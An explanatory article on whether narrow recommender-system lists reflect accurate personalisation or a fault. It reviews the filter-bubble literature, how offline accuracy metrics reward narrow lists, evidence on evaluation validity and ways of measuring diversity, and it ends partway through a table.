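# Echo chambers in recommender systems: how to judge whether narrow personalisation is accuracy or a fault

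## What recommenders do and what the dispute is about

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue and ranks them. Streaming services use recommenders to fill their home screens, shops use them to suggest products, and news sites and social networks use them to decide which stories and posts come first. Early social media feeds put the newest post at the top, according to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*. The industry has since moved to ranked selection, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes TikTok as an almost purely algorithm-driven platform.

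A recommender works from what a person has already chosen, so it tends to offer more of the same. People disagree about whether that is a success or a fault. The dispute is usually described in terms of filter bubbles and echo chambers, which many writers treat as the same thing. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a system shows a user, caused by automated personalisation. An echo chamber is a setting in which repeated exposure to similar material strengthens a person's existing tastes or beliefs. A filter bubble can occur without an echo chamber, since a service may show someone a very narrow list without changing their tastes. What a system shows (exposure) may also differ from what the person goes on to watch, read or buy (consumption).

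### From recorded choices to a ranked list

A recommender starts from a record of users' clicks, plays, purchases and ratings. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) divides the work into steps. The software first filters the catalogue down to a set of candidates, using broad criteria such as language or type of content. A predictive model then scores each candidate by how likely the user is to engage with it, for example by watching a video to the end. The candidates with the highest scores make the list, which might be a top ten. Whatever the user does next is added to the record and changes later rankings. This cycle is called the feedback loop.

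The scores often come from collaborative filtering, a family of methods that predicts one person's choices from the choices of other people. Take a viewer, Dev, who has played *Notting Hill* and *Pretty Woman*, and three other viewers:

| Viewer | Films played | Films in common with Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | *Notting Hill*, *Pretty Woman*, *Sleepless in Seattle* | 2 |
| Ben | *Notting Hill*, *Die Hard*, *Speed* | 1 |
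| Carla | *Die Hard*, *Speed*, *Mad Max* | 0 |

A crude method gives each viewer a weight equal to the number of films they have in common with Dev. It then scores each film Dev has not seen by adding up the weights of the people who played it. *Sleepless in Seattle* gets 2, all of it from Ana. *Die Hard* and *Speed* get 1 each from Ben. Carla's weight is zero, so her viewing adds nothing, and *Mad Max* gets 0. If the screen has room for one film, Dev gets another romance, even though the method uses only the overlap between viewing histories and has no information about genre. If Dev plays the film, Ana's weight rises to 3, and the next film she watches will beat *Die Hard* by a wider margin than *Sleepless in Seattle* did. Commercial systems replace this counting with statistical models fitted to far larger records, but they also assume that people with similar histories will make similar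 choices.

Developers commonly evaluate a recommender with a held-out test on stored user histories. They hide part of each history, have the system use the rest to produce a ranked list for each user, and check how many of the hidden items appear in it. A system that recovers more of them counts as more accurate. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, calls this the typical offline setting and says it is popular because it is easy to run and anyone can run it on public data. Online evaluation compares versions of a system on live users, so it requires a running service.

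A held-out test scores a recommender on how well its suggestions match the user's recorded choices. Recommending a film the user would have loved but never came across therefore counts as a miss. Much of the disagreement over narrow lists is about how far to trust such scores.

### Where the worry came from

Personal media began as a hopeful idea. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newspaper and newswire and write its owner a summary. He called the result the Daily Me and described it as a newspaper "printed in an edition of one" (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2016, *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*).

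The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the same product. His *Republic.com* (2001) argues that democracy depends on shared experiences and on people meeting topics and ideas they would not have chosen in advance. Newspapers and broadcasters used to supply both. Sunstein warns that people who see only what they ask for would hear ever louder "echoes of our own voices", and the book did much to popularise the term echo chamber. In his account, readers do the filtering. Boston Review's *Is the Internet Bad for Democracy?*, the magazine's presentation of a Sunstein essay, describes the danger as people's growing ability to shut out what they would rather avoid.

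Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser argued that platforms were filtering on the reader's behalf. In a 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, Pariser, a progressive who made a point of following conservatives, said that they had disappeared from his Facebook feed after Facebook registered that he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He also asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 protests there. One friend's first page of results was full of the protests, while another's did not mention them. His book *The Filter Bubble*, published the same year, opens with a similar pair of searches for "BP" after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

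Pariser used cases like these to argue that each person online has a "personal, unique universe of information", and that people do not decide what gets into it and cannot see what the filter leaves out. His book also describes a cycle he called the "you loop", in which a click signals interest in a topic, so more of that topic appears, which primes the person to click on it again.

The book's exact claim is hard to state because it describes several different problems. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) collect passages from the book about people indoctrinating themselves with their own ideas, fewer chance encounters, stronger confirmation bias, and too many stories about sex, power and gossip. These problems need not occur together. For example, a feed full of gossip can cover many subjects, and someone whose feed is confined to medieval history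 can still learn something new every day.

Pariser also gave mixed answers on whether the worry applies to films. In the text of *The Filter Bubble* reprinted in *Who Built America?*, he calls filtering information about consumer products "fairly harmless" and says the trouble starts when personalisation affects how people think. In his TED talk, however, he uses the example of Netflix customers who queue *Rashomon* because they would like to be people who have seen it, then watch *Ace Ventura* for the fourth time. On this account, a filter that relies mainly on what people click first serves their impulses and neglects what they aspire to watch. This objection applies to entertainment without any premise about democracy.

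### Three ways to read a narrow list

One view is that narrowing is a sign of good personalisation. Erik Bernhardsson defended it in *The Filter Bubble is Silly and you Can't Guess What Happened Next* (2014), written from that year's RecSys, the main research conference on recommenders. He argued that a system should respect the user's intent. Someone who searches for "banana" wants bananas, and someone who orders in an Indian restaurant expects Indian food. He accepted that a system can fail by mistakenly recommending the wrong thing or by serving an agenda other than the user's. He expected competition to correct the second failure, just as diners eventually find the better restaurant.

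The analogy suits a search engine better than a home screen, because a search query states what the user wants, as a diner's order does. A viewer who opens a streaming service hasn't asked for anything yet, so the system has to infer what they want from past behaviour. A history of seventy romances is evidence of what the viewer likes, but it isn't a request for ten more.

A related defence is that when people's consumption does narrow, they mostly narrow it themselves. Eytan Bakshy, who studied the matter at Facebook, told Communications of the ACM that if any filtering was happening, it came from users' limited time and attention. Pariser called the research "good science" but answered that the bubble was still there, though smaller than he had expected. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) reached a stronger result with simulated users. Each user drifted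 towards increasingly similar items even without recommendations, and recommendations reduced this drift but made different users' consumption more alike.

Others hold that the filtering itself does harm. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated recommendations for users in MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, and got nearly the opposite of Aridor and colleagues' result. Long exposure to recommendations substantially reduced the diversity of what users saw, and a user who had ended up in a narrow range could not easily leave it by changing only their own ratings. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treat narrowing exposure and shifting interests as separate effects and trace how each can reinforce itself. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025)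 defines the filter bubble as a condition in which algorithms put relevance first "at the expense of diversity". That definition assumes a loss of diversity that anyone judging a system would want to measure. The opposing simulations by Aridor and colleagues and Noordeh and colleagues cannot settle whether real systems cause that loss either, because simulated users behave as the modeller assumed they would.

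The remaining view is that the usual tests measure the wrong thing, so a high accuracy score cannot distinguish a well-fitted list from a faulty one. People who build recommenders have long made this point. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) traces it to a 2006 paper by McNee and colleagues, which argued that "being accurate is not enough". A list can score well and still bore the person who gets it. Steck argued more specifically that a system trained for accuracy on limited data can fill its list with a user's main interest and crowd out the lesser ones, even when the data are unbiased. Steck warned that such lists risk narrowing the person's interests over time, an effect "similar to" that of echo chambers or filter bubbles. Bernhardsson's two exceptions, a hidden agenda and stupidity, do not cover this fault, because it can occur without either.

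Pariser had made a similar point in a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, published as *The Filter Bubble*. He said Netflix's method predicted ratings well but was "conservative": it would recommend a film the viewer will give four stars over one with an even chance of five stars or one. The second film's expected rating is three stars, so a system that ranks by expected rating makes no mistake in choosing the first. But an expected rating doesn't show whether anyone wants a safe four-star film every night.

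MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind is asking how Google helped turn the internet into an echo chamber* links this view to the fear of harm. In the DeepMind work by Jiang and colleagues, the algorithms that prioritised accuracy more degenerated much faster. Joseph Konstan, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who had studied filter bubbles, was not surprised, because researchers had long known of the tension between predicting well and exploring.

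### The critics, and how far their case reaches

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues draw the most useful distinction in the critical literature, between self-selected and pre-selected personalisation. In self-selected personalisation, people choose their own sources, for example by following only like-minded accounts. In pre-selected personalisation, a website or advertiser selects content for them, often without their deliberate choice or knowledge. Sunstein mainly feared self-selection, and Pariser feared pre-selection. The two overlap when someone deliberately chooses pre-selection, for example by using Facebook because it ranks its feed.

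Giving users more control does not solve the problem either. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, compared a traditional news recommender interface with one that was more transparent and gave readers more control. Readers became more aware that they were in a filter bubble, but what they then read changed in different ways, depending on their preferences. Some apparently stayed in the bubble even after noticing it.

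Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded that the evidence available in 2016 did not warrant strong worries. One study had found that personalisation changed about 11% of Google search results, but they acknowledged that nobody could tell whether that was a lot. Personalisation on news sites was still at an early stage, and there was little long-term research on pre-selection. They also doubted that the technology worked well enough to trap anyone, because people clicked on only 0.1% to 0.5% of targeted advertisements, though they conceded that a dislike of advertising might explain the figure. They warned that real problems could follow if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source of information. Feeds that rely almost wholly on ranking have since become common, so their argument that the technology was too weak is now much less convincing.

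Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, argued that neither Pariser nor Sunstein had defined their terms clearly, so each empirical study had to supply its own definition and the results did not form a coherent picture. Three studies from 2018 found large overlaps between the search results of people with different interests. Bruns described the concern as a moral panic of the kind most new media provoke, and argued that the filter that matters is "in our heads", in how people interpret what they encounter.

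Part of this case does not apply to a film service. Under Bruns's own working definition, which does not mention ranking software, a filter bubble arises when a group of people choose to communicate with each other to the exclusion of outsiders. Evidence that such groups are rare is good evidence about social networks, but it has little bearing on whether a ranked list of films has dropped half of somebody's interests.

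Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, separates two claims that Pariser conflated. The technological claim is that a person's choices affect what an algorithm recommends next, which can narrow the range on offer. The societal claim is that personalisation cuts people off from challenging views and polarises politics. Dahlgren finds the technological claim strong but trivial and the societal claim interesting but poorly supported. He complains that defenders of the filter bubble thesis advance the societal claim, then retreat to the technological one when challenged.

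Two of Dahlgren's other arguments apply directly to recommenders. The first is that collaborative filtering works against isolation because it draws on a crowd and can bring other people's discoveries into a feed. This effect is limited in Dev's case because the people who already resemble Dev have the most weight, which is why the only free slot went to a romance instead of *Die Hard*. The second argument is better. Software can observe a choice, which is an action, but not a preference, which is a state of mind. Someone may pick a film about journalism because the actors are good. Dahlgren uses this argument against the idea that algorithms will come to mirror our desires perfectly, but it also weakens the defence of narrow lists, which assumes that past choices show what the viewer wants.

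Critics are right that nobody should simply assume a filter bubble exists, but that does not show that a given system is free of one. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found three different phenomena being studied under the same label: narrow output from the algorithm, narrowing in what users do, and preferences that harden. A null result on one of these is little evidence about the other two. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, conclude that researchers have demonstrated every link in the loop from engagement to recommendations to beliefs and back, often with small effects that depend on context. However, no one has measured the whole loop consistently in one place.

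Recommenders also differ in whether they diversify their lists. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (2023), by the same three writers, notes that those in commercial use typically include some step to do this, which more basic ones may lack. A simulation of collaborative filtering without that step therefore can't establish that a streaming service is at fault, nor can a study of Google News establish that it isn't. A claim between Dahlgren's trivial one and the speculative one is that a particular recommender gives particular people lists narrower than their interests, and that this harms them. Anyone with access to the lists and the users' histories can test at least the first part of that claim.

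### One viewer, three lists

A small example makes the disagreement concrete. Steck's paper describes a viewer who has played 70 romance films and 30 action films. To keep the arithmetic simple, every film belongs to one genre only. The service has room for ten recommendations, and three versions of its software produce three lists:

- List A has 10 romance films.
- List B has 7 romance films and 3 action films.
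- List C has 5 romance films and 5 action films.

Each list has some merit. List A contains only the viewer's favourite genre. List B matches the proportions in the viewing history. List C gives the two genres equal room, which is the most variety possible when the catalogue contains only those two. A real catalogue would also include documentaries and children's films, and all three lists would keep the viewer to genres they had already watched. Pariser's complaint about invisible editing fits list A best, because nothing on the screen shows the viewer that the action films are missing. Bernhardsson could defend any of the three, depending on what the viewer wanted that evening.

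The history may belong to a household, in which case the 30 action films could be one person's entire taste. Steck points out that recommenders crowd out the less active users of a shared account. The history also doesn't show what the service displayed while the viewer was building it up. If earlier versions of the software favoured romance, some of those 70 plays reflect what it promoted rather than what the viewer preferred.

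## Why accuracy tests reward narrow lists

In a held-out test, developers score a list of recommendations against a set of hidden plays, mostly using precision, recall or nDCG. All three add up hits film by film and don't measure how the films on a list relate to one another, so a list of ten near-identical romances can get full marks.

### Precision, recall and nDCG

In early research on recommenders, systems predicted the rating a user would give each item, and researchers measured the average error. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) describes how the field later moved to scoring ranked lists, because most applications show users a list.

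Suppose a test hides five films that a viewer played, and the system returns a list of ten. Three of the hidden films appear on it, in first, fourth and ninth place.

Precision is the share of the list that is hits, here 3/10 = 0.30. Recall is the share of the hidden films that appear in the list, here 3/5 = 0.60. For one viewer and a fixed list length, precision and recall always rank two lists the same way, because each divides the number of hits by a constant. Neither depends on the order of the films in the list.

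The third score, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit to hits near the top. A hit in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.43 in fourth and 0.30 in ninth. The example list earns 1.73 points. A list with all five hidden films in the first five positions would earn the maximum of 2.95, so the example's nDCG is 1.73/2.95 = 0.59. The same three hits would give an nDCG of 0.72 in the top three places and 0.31 in the bottom three.

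The expected number of hits in a list is the sum of each film's chance of being a hit. To maximise that sum, a system picks the ten films with the highest chances, however alike they are. Under nDCG, it should also put the most likely films first.

### Steck's thought experiment

*Calibrated Recommendations* shows where this rule leads for the viewer with 70 romance and 30 action films. In the simplest version of Steck's thought experiment, the system knows the genre split and nothing about individual films. If it always guesses romance, it will be right about 70% of the hidden plays. If it guesses romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, it will be right about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Each romance on a list of ten is therefore worth 0.7 expected matches and each action film 0.3:

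| List | Calculation | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 romance | 10 × 0.7 | 7.0 |
| B: 7 romance, 3 action | 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 | 5.8 |
| C: 5 romance, 5 action | 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 | 5.0 |

These figures count genre matches. Matches on the exact film would be much rarer, but the lists would rank in the same order if both genres had equally many titles. Replacing an action film with a romance always adds 0.4 matches, so the score keeps rising until no action films are left. Even a slight preference is enough to favour the narrow list. For someone with 51 romance and 49 action films, an all-romance list gets 5.1 expected matches and an even split gets 5.0.

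Steck calls this scenario extreme, since real services know a good deal about individual films. The second version therefore gives each film its own popularity. The chance that the viewer plays a film is now the chance of choosing its genre multiplied by the chance of choosing that film within the genre. Using MovieLens data, Steck estimated that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth most popular. This viewer chooses romance 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as often as action, so the tenth most popular romance is still 2.33/2.1 = 1.11 times as likely to be played as the most popular action film. The most accurate list is therefore again list A.

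A small change in the viewer's history would alter this result. With 67 romance and 33 action films, the genre ratio would be 2.03, and the best action film would displace the tenth romance. The calculation also assumes that the leading film in each genre has the same share of its genre's viewing. An action film with an unusually large share of all action viewing could also get onto the list. So accuracy does not always eliminate a smaller interest, but it can eliminate even one that makes up 30% of someone's viewing.

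Steck also shows that a system can model a viewer's choices perfectly and still produce list A. Suppose the viewer chooses a genre and then a film within it, and the system has learned the exact probabilities of those choices. If it used them to draw a genre at random and then a film for each place on the list, the result would tend towards list B. If it ranks all films by their probability, it produces list A. Ranking scores better because random draws sometimes put an unlikely film near the top. A narrow list may therefore fail to reflect a viewer's taste, but it doesn't prove that the system has modelled that taste wrongly.

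### Ten recommendations, one film watched

Precision counts all ten films on a list, but a viewer will probably watch only one in an evening. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that this mismatch explains part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and variety. They build a small model based on Steck's 70/30 viewer.

Each evening, the viewer wants either romance, with probability 0.7, or action, with probability 0.3. A film from the other genre is worth nothing that evening. The value of a film from the right genre is drawn at random from an exponential distribution, so most are worth a little and a few are worth a lot. The system cannot observe which genre the viewer wants or predict which films will be worth a lot. The viewer looks through the list and watches the best film on it.

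If the average value is 1, the best of n films in the right genre has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That comes to 1.833 for three films, 2.283 for five, 2.593 for seven and 2.929 for ten. The expected value of the film the viewer watches is then:

- List A: 0.7 × 2.929 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.05
- List B: 0.7 × 2.593 + 0.3 × 1.833 = 2.37
- List C: 0.7 × 2.283 + 0.3 × 2.283 = 2.28

List B has the higher expected value, and no other split of ten films does better. The tenth romance on list A adds only 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07, because a viewer in the mood for romance already has nine to choose from. A first action film would add 0.3, because without it a viewer in the mood for action has nothing to watch.

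If the system adds up the value of all ten films instead, lists A, B and C score 7.0, 5.8 and 5.0, as in Steck's first calculation. Only the number of films that count has changed. Peng and colleagues note that research on web search had already linked variety to the aim of showing each person at least one satisfactory result. Someone who searches for "pandas" may want the animal or the Python software package, so a page with both is safer than ten links about the animal.

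List B's win depends partly on the assumption that film values follow an exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues prove that as lists grow very long, the best share for each genre is proportional to its probability raised to a power that depends on how film values vary. A power of 1 gives the 70/30 split, a power of 0 gives every genre an equal share, and powers above 1 give the main genre more than 70%. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power is 1/2 and the best split is about 60/40. If a few films are worth far more than the rest, as in a Pareto distribution, the power is above 1, because another romance is still worth adding when it might be one of the exceptional films.

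The table gives these long-list splits and the model's results for the three lists of ten. In the first two rows, a film in the right genre either satisfies the viewer or doesn't, and the figures are the probability that at least one film does. The other rows give the expected value of the best film.

| Value of a film in the right genre | Best split for very long lists | List A | List B | List C |
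|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies with a 40% chance | 50/50 | 0.696 | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| Satisfies with a 10% chance | 50/50 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.410 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 60/40 | 0.636 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 70/30 | 2.05 | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 84/16 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.06 |

List B does well in most rows, but list A comes out slightly ahead in the second, where each film has a low chance of success and ten films are too few to cover even the main genre properly. Peng and colleagues similarly calculated that the best selection was narrower for short lists than for long ones, especially if the viewer strongly preferred one genre. Anyone who uses the model to defend a varied home screen therefore needs to know roughly how often a recommendation succeeds.

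The model also implies that a genre that is harder to get right should take up more of a very long list. Peng and colleagues compare this to a supermarket, which gives more space to ice cream than to milk even though more people buy milk, because almost any milk will do but people who want ice cream have particular flavours in mind. Suppose each romance satisfies this viewer half the time on a romance night, but each action film satisfies them only a fifth of the time on an action night. A very long list should then be about three-quarters action. The viewer's 70/30 history does not affect that share, although it matters a great deal in a list of ten.

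Variety can still help when the viewer watches more than one film. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best split stays at about 60/40 until the viewer watches roughly 40% of a long list. The argument depends on uncertainty about what the viewer wants now. If the system could tell that this was a romance night, list A would be the best of the three.

Peng and colleagues call their model stylised, and most of their theorems apply only to very long lists. It assumes that every film belongs to one genre and that the viewer wants one genre at a time, though in one case they show that the best split is the same if the viewer is sometimes open to both. It leaves out fairness and any liking for variety in itself, which could be further reasons to diversify. They also advise against reading it as an argument for uniform lists when people use everything on the list. The argument is mathematical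 and uses no data from real viewers, so it shows that list B can be the better choice for someone who cares only about finding a good film, but not that people prefer it.

### Blank entries in the record

This section has so far assumed that the hidden plays are a fair sample of what the viewer likes, but real records are much patchier. According to Otero and Parapar, the MovieLens 32M dataset has 200,948 users and 87,585 films, and its 32 million ratings cover only 0.182% of the possible user-film pairs. A standard held-out test counts any recommendation from the other 99.8% as a miss.

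People can only play what they encounter, and they encounter popular and heavily promoted titles more often than obscure ones. Researchers therefore describe the blanks in the record as data "missing not at random". A system that recommends well-known films is more likely to match something in the record than one that finds an obscure film the user would have enjoyed just as much.

Earlier recommendations distort the record in the same way. A viewer might like romance and action equally and play one in ten of the films the service recommends, whatever the genre. If an earlier version of the software recommended 700 romances and 300 action films, the viewer's history contains 70 romances and 30 action films. By Steck's arithmetic, a test on that history gives list A 7.0 expected matches and list C 5.0, even though list C fits the viewer's taste exactly. List A's high score partly reflects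 its resemblance to the old software's recommendations. The next version may then train on the same records.

*Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015) reached a similar conclusion with a simple model of users who either choose products for themselves or follow recommendations. Because the system had influenced some of the recorded choices, conventional tests could overestimate how well it matched users' real preferences. Recommending items that users had never seen lowers the score, because tests count those items as misses. A test can therefore score a system too high if it resembles its predecessor and too low if it differs.

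This bias favours whatever people were already seeing, which is not always a narrow list. If the old software had deliberately promoted a wide range of genres, the records would contain more variety and a broad list would do better. To judge a particular system, it helps to have a log of what each user saw as well as what they chose, because without one nobody can tell a film the user rejected from one that never appeared.

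### Checking the scores against fuller records

Filling in the blanks can show how much they matter. Researchers have done this for a few small groups by asking people about many more films, or by showing them almost everything in a small catalogue. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) used two such datasets to check whether ordinary held-out tests identify the best systems.

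For films, the researchers used an extension of MovieLens in which 51 active users said how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms had recommended. For short videos, they used KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese platform Kuaishou with watching records for 99.6% of the possible pairs between 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. They trained 45 recommendation models in various settings, which gave 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They ranked the configurations once with ordinary tests on sparse records and again with the dense records. They also varied which items the systems could choose from, how long the lists were and how strong a reaction had to be to count as a hit.

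The comparison of the rankings used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.43 means the two tests agree on which system is better for about 72% of pairs of systems.

On MovieLens, the highest τ for any design was 0.43, for lists of 100 films. For top-ten lists of films that people were very interested in watching, which the researchers considered the most practical target, the highest τ was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. The system that did best on those top-ten lists ranked 40th in the ordinary test that agreed most closely with the dense one, and no higher than 23rd in any version of the ordinary test.

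On KuaiRec, the ordinary test's ranking of systems correlated negatively with the ranking from the dense records under every design, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the two rankings disagreed on the order of about four in five pairs of systems. A developer choosing between systems would have done better to reverse the ordinary test's ranking.

Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the difference. They suggest it may come partly from treating watching time as a rating, and partly from KuaiRec's lack of usable time order, which forced them to split the data without regard to date. The agreement on MovieLens may be too high, because its creators favoured popular films when choosing which ones people would judge. Fifty-one active users are also a small and unusual group. The study did not measure how varied the lists were, so it doesn't show that ordinary tests are biased towards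 narrow ones. But it undermines the claim that a system must suit its users because it came top in a held-out test.

Collecting dense records is expensive, so Otero and Parapar tried using a language model to fill in missing ratings. They gave the model part of each user's rating history and asked it to write a short description of the user's tastes, with instructions for judging new items. The same model then scored films that the user had not rated but at least one of the tested systems had recommended. Depending on the version of the experiment, it based these scores on the description, the raw history or both. They used 500 users from each dataset and compared 31 recommender configurations.

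The model first scored MovieLens films that users had already rated. Given only the raw history, it was off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Given both the description and the history, it was off by 0.91 points, but ranking the recommenders by nDCG produced the same order with its scores as with human ratings. Errors on individual films can evidently cancel out when comparing systems.

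Filling in the missing ratings changed the rankings more. The τ between the new ranking and the one based on human ratings alone was between 0.77 and 0.82. Otero and Parapar also measured how closely a system's score correlated with the average popularity of the films it recommended. With both the description and the history, this correlation fell by about 0.2, which suggests that scores on the fuller test depended less on recommending popular films. With the raw history alone, the results were mixed. Otero and Parapar suspect that a list of familiar titles leads the language model to favour other well-known ones.

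The improvement did not carry over to Goodbooks, a dataset limited to 10,000 popular books. The link between score and popularity strengthened by 0.02 to 0.18 in every version when measured by nDCG, but hardly changed or weakened slightly when measured by average precision, another ranking score. Every book in the catalogue was already popular, so there were no obscure titles for the language model to help.

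Nobody knows how many of the new labels are right, because no human had judged those items. The weaker link with popularity is encouraging, but a test can become less biased towards popular items without becoming more accurate about individual tastes. The labels could also repeat the bias of earlier recommendations. If earlier software rarely showed a viewer action films, the language model will be given a history dominated by romance, describe the viewer as a romance fan and probably mark down action films that the viewer never had a chance to choose.

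### The complaint and the defence

Well before these experiments, Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues stated in a 2004 review, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, that good accuracy alone does not give users an effective and satisfying experience. In *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that the focus on accuracy was misguided and had even harmed the field, because the most accurate recommendations by the standard measures were sometimes not the most useful. They offered informal arguments rather than an experiment, and called for evaluation centred on users.

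*A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) gives the example of an online travel agency that recommends places the customer has already visited. The recommendations match the customer's taste but are useless. Repetition is not always a fault, since people rewatch films and return to favourite hotels. Whether a correct prediction is useful depends on what the person wants from the service, and accuracy scores don't measure that.

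The complaint did not change research habits much. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) examined 117 papers on recommenders from two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019. Over 92% relied entirely on offline experiments. Even at RecSys, which invites research on users, almost three in four papers did. The McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Vietnam War, is the habit of making decisions based only on what is easy to measure.

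Jannach and Bauer argue that a shop gains little by correctly predicting a purchase the customer would have made anyway, and may lose the chance to sell something else. They also cite several studies in which offline results poorly predicted how well a system worked in practice. A small improvement in accuracy may not be real, since some published gains came from comparing a new method with a badly tuned older one.

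Researchers still use offline tests partly because they are easy to run and repeatable, so researchers anywhere can compare a new method with older ones on the same data, as Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*. They cite a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on offline evaluation. Most academics cannot run live experiments, and even companies cannot test every idea on customers. An offline test that eliminates clearly bad methods is useful even if it ranks the good ones poorly, although the KuaiRec results show that developers need to check on their own data whether it eliminates the bad ones.

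Jannach and Bauer accept that relevance is also necessary. They consider models of long-term preference particularly valuable on the landing page of a shop or media service, where the system doesn't yet know what the person has come for. The same is true of the viewer with the 70/30 history. In Peng and colleagues' model, replacing the three action films on list B with three documentaries that this viewer never wants would lower the expected value of the best film from 2.37 to 1.82. List A, at 2.05, would then be the better list, even though it looks less varied.

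Accuracy scores are therefore most useful for comparing lists with the same mix of genres. If two systems each offer seven romances and three action films, and one recovers more of the viewer's hidden plays, that is some evidence that it chooses better films, though the record has gaps. The scores are a much poorer basis for choosing between lists A and B, because list A's lead of 7.0 to 5.8 follows from the 70/30 split alone.

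## How to define and measure narrowness

Accuracy scores can't show whether list A is too narrow, so judging it requires a measure of variety. Researchers have proposed many, and the common ones give different results for which of the three lists is best. They also apply to different things, so anyone choosing a measure must first decide what to count.

### What to count, and against what

Suppose the viewer gets list B every evening but only plays the romances. Their consumption is then narrow, even though their exposure is as varied as their history. A researcher would see the narrowness in viewing logs but not in copies of the home screen.

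A service can also be varied for each user but narrow overall. If it sends everyone the same five romances and five action films, each list is mixed, but the whole audience sees only ten titles. Within-user diversity (how varied one person's items are) is then high, while between-user diversity (how much people's items differ from one another) is zero.

Measured narrowness also depends on the categories used. Ten romance films all fall into one category if films are sorted by genre, but they may fall into several if sorted by country or decade. A news feed can cover politics, sport and science while all its political stories favour the same side, so viewpoint needs its own measures, separate from those for topic.

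Finally, a score needs something to compare it with, such as the catalogue, the user's history, other users or the same user a month ago. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022) uses the last of these, defining a filter bubble as a drop over time in any kind of variety among the items a system recommends to a user. By that definition, a service that has shown the viewer list A since they joined has not put them in a bubble, because variety has not decreased. A service that moved them from list C to list B has put them in one, even though list B is closer to what they watch. The definition works well for detecting change, but it can't be used to judge whether a list was too narrow to begin with.

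### Three kinds of bubble

Albert and colleagues found that the term "filter bubble" is used for three phenomena (narrow exposure, narrowing behaviour and reinforced preference) and chose a typical study of each.

*How should we measure filter bubbles?* (2023) followed real readers of two western European news sites that used collaborative filtering. The topics of recommended articles became slightly less varied in the first weeks after sign-up, but the researchers found no evidence that political variety fell. Whether the recommendations appeared to narrow therefore depended on the category used to measure variety.

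Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), for example, studied narrowing behaviour in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, using a simulation in which they measured what users consumed but not what the system showed them. Gausen and colleagues (2022) studied reinforced preference by modelling a social network under four ways of selecting posts, including by date and by popularity, and tracking how users' preferences changed. They also measured exposure, so one study can cover more than one kind of narrowness.

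A person's tastes or opinions harden in both echo chambers and preference bubbles, but Albert and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. In an echo chamber, people mainly select for themselves, while in a preference bubble the recommender is the main influence. A researcher who observes only the hardening can't tell which one it is.

If the service repeatedly shows the 70/30 viewer list A, their exposure is narrow. If they then stop playing action films on the service, their behaviour has narrowed too, but perhaps only because the service no longer offers them any. A researcher can't tell from viewing logs alone whether the viewer's preference has also changed, and would have to offer them action films again, ask them, or find out what they watch elsewhere.

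### Within one user and between users

Anwar and colleagues combine the two kinds of diversity in one measure. They give each item a position on a line that stands for genre. A user's average position shows what they generally watch, and the variance around that average shows how widely they range. Between-user diversity is the variance of the users' averages. Within-user diversity is the mean of the users' own variances. The strength of the filter bubble is the first divided by the second:

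filter-bubble effect = between-user diversity ÷ within-user diversity

The ratio is high when each person stays within a narrow range and those ranges are far apart. The table shows the ratio for four pairs of viewers. Each viewer watches ten films, which are placed on the line from 0 (romance) to 1 (action).

| What the two viewers watch | Between-user | Within-user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 romance and 1 action; 1 romance and 9 action | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.78 |
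| 7 romance and 3 action; 3 romance and 7 action | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
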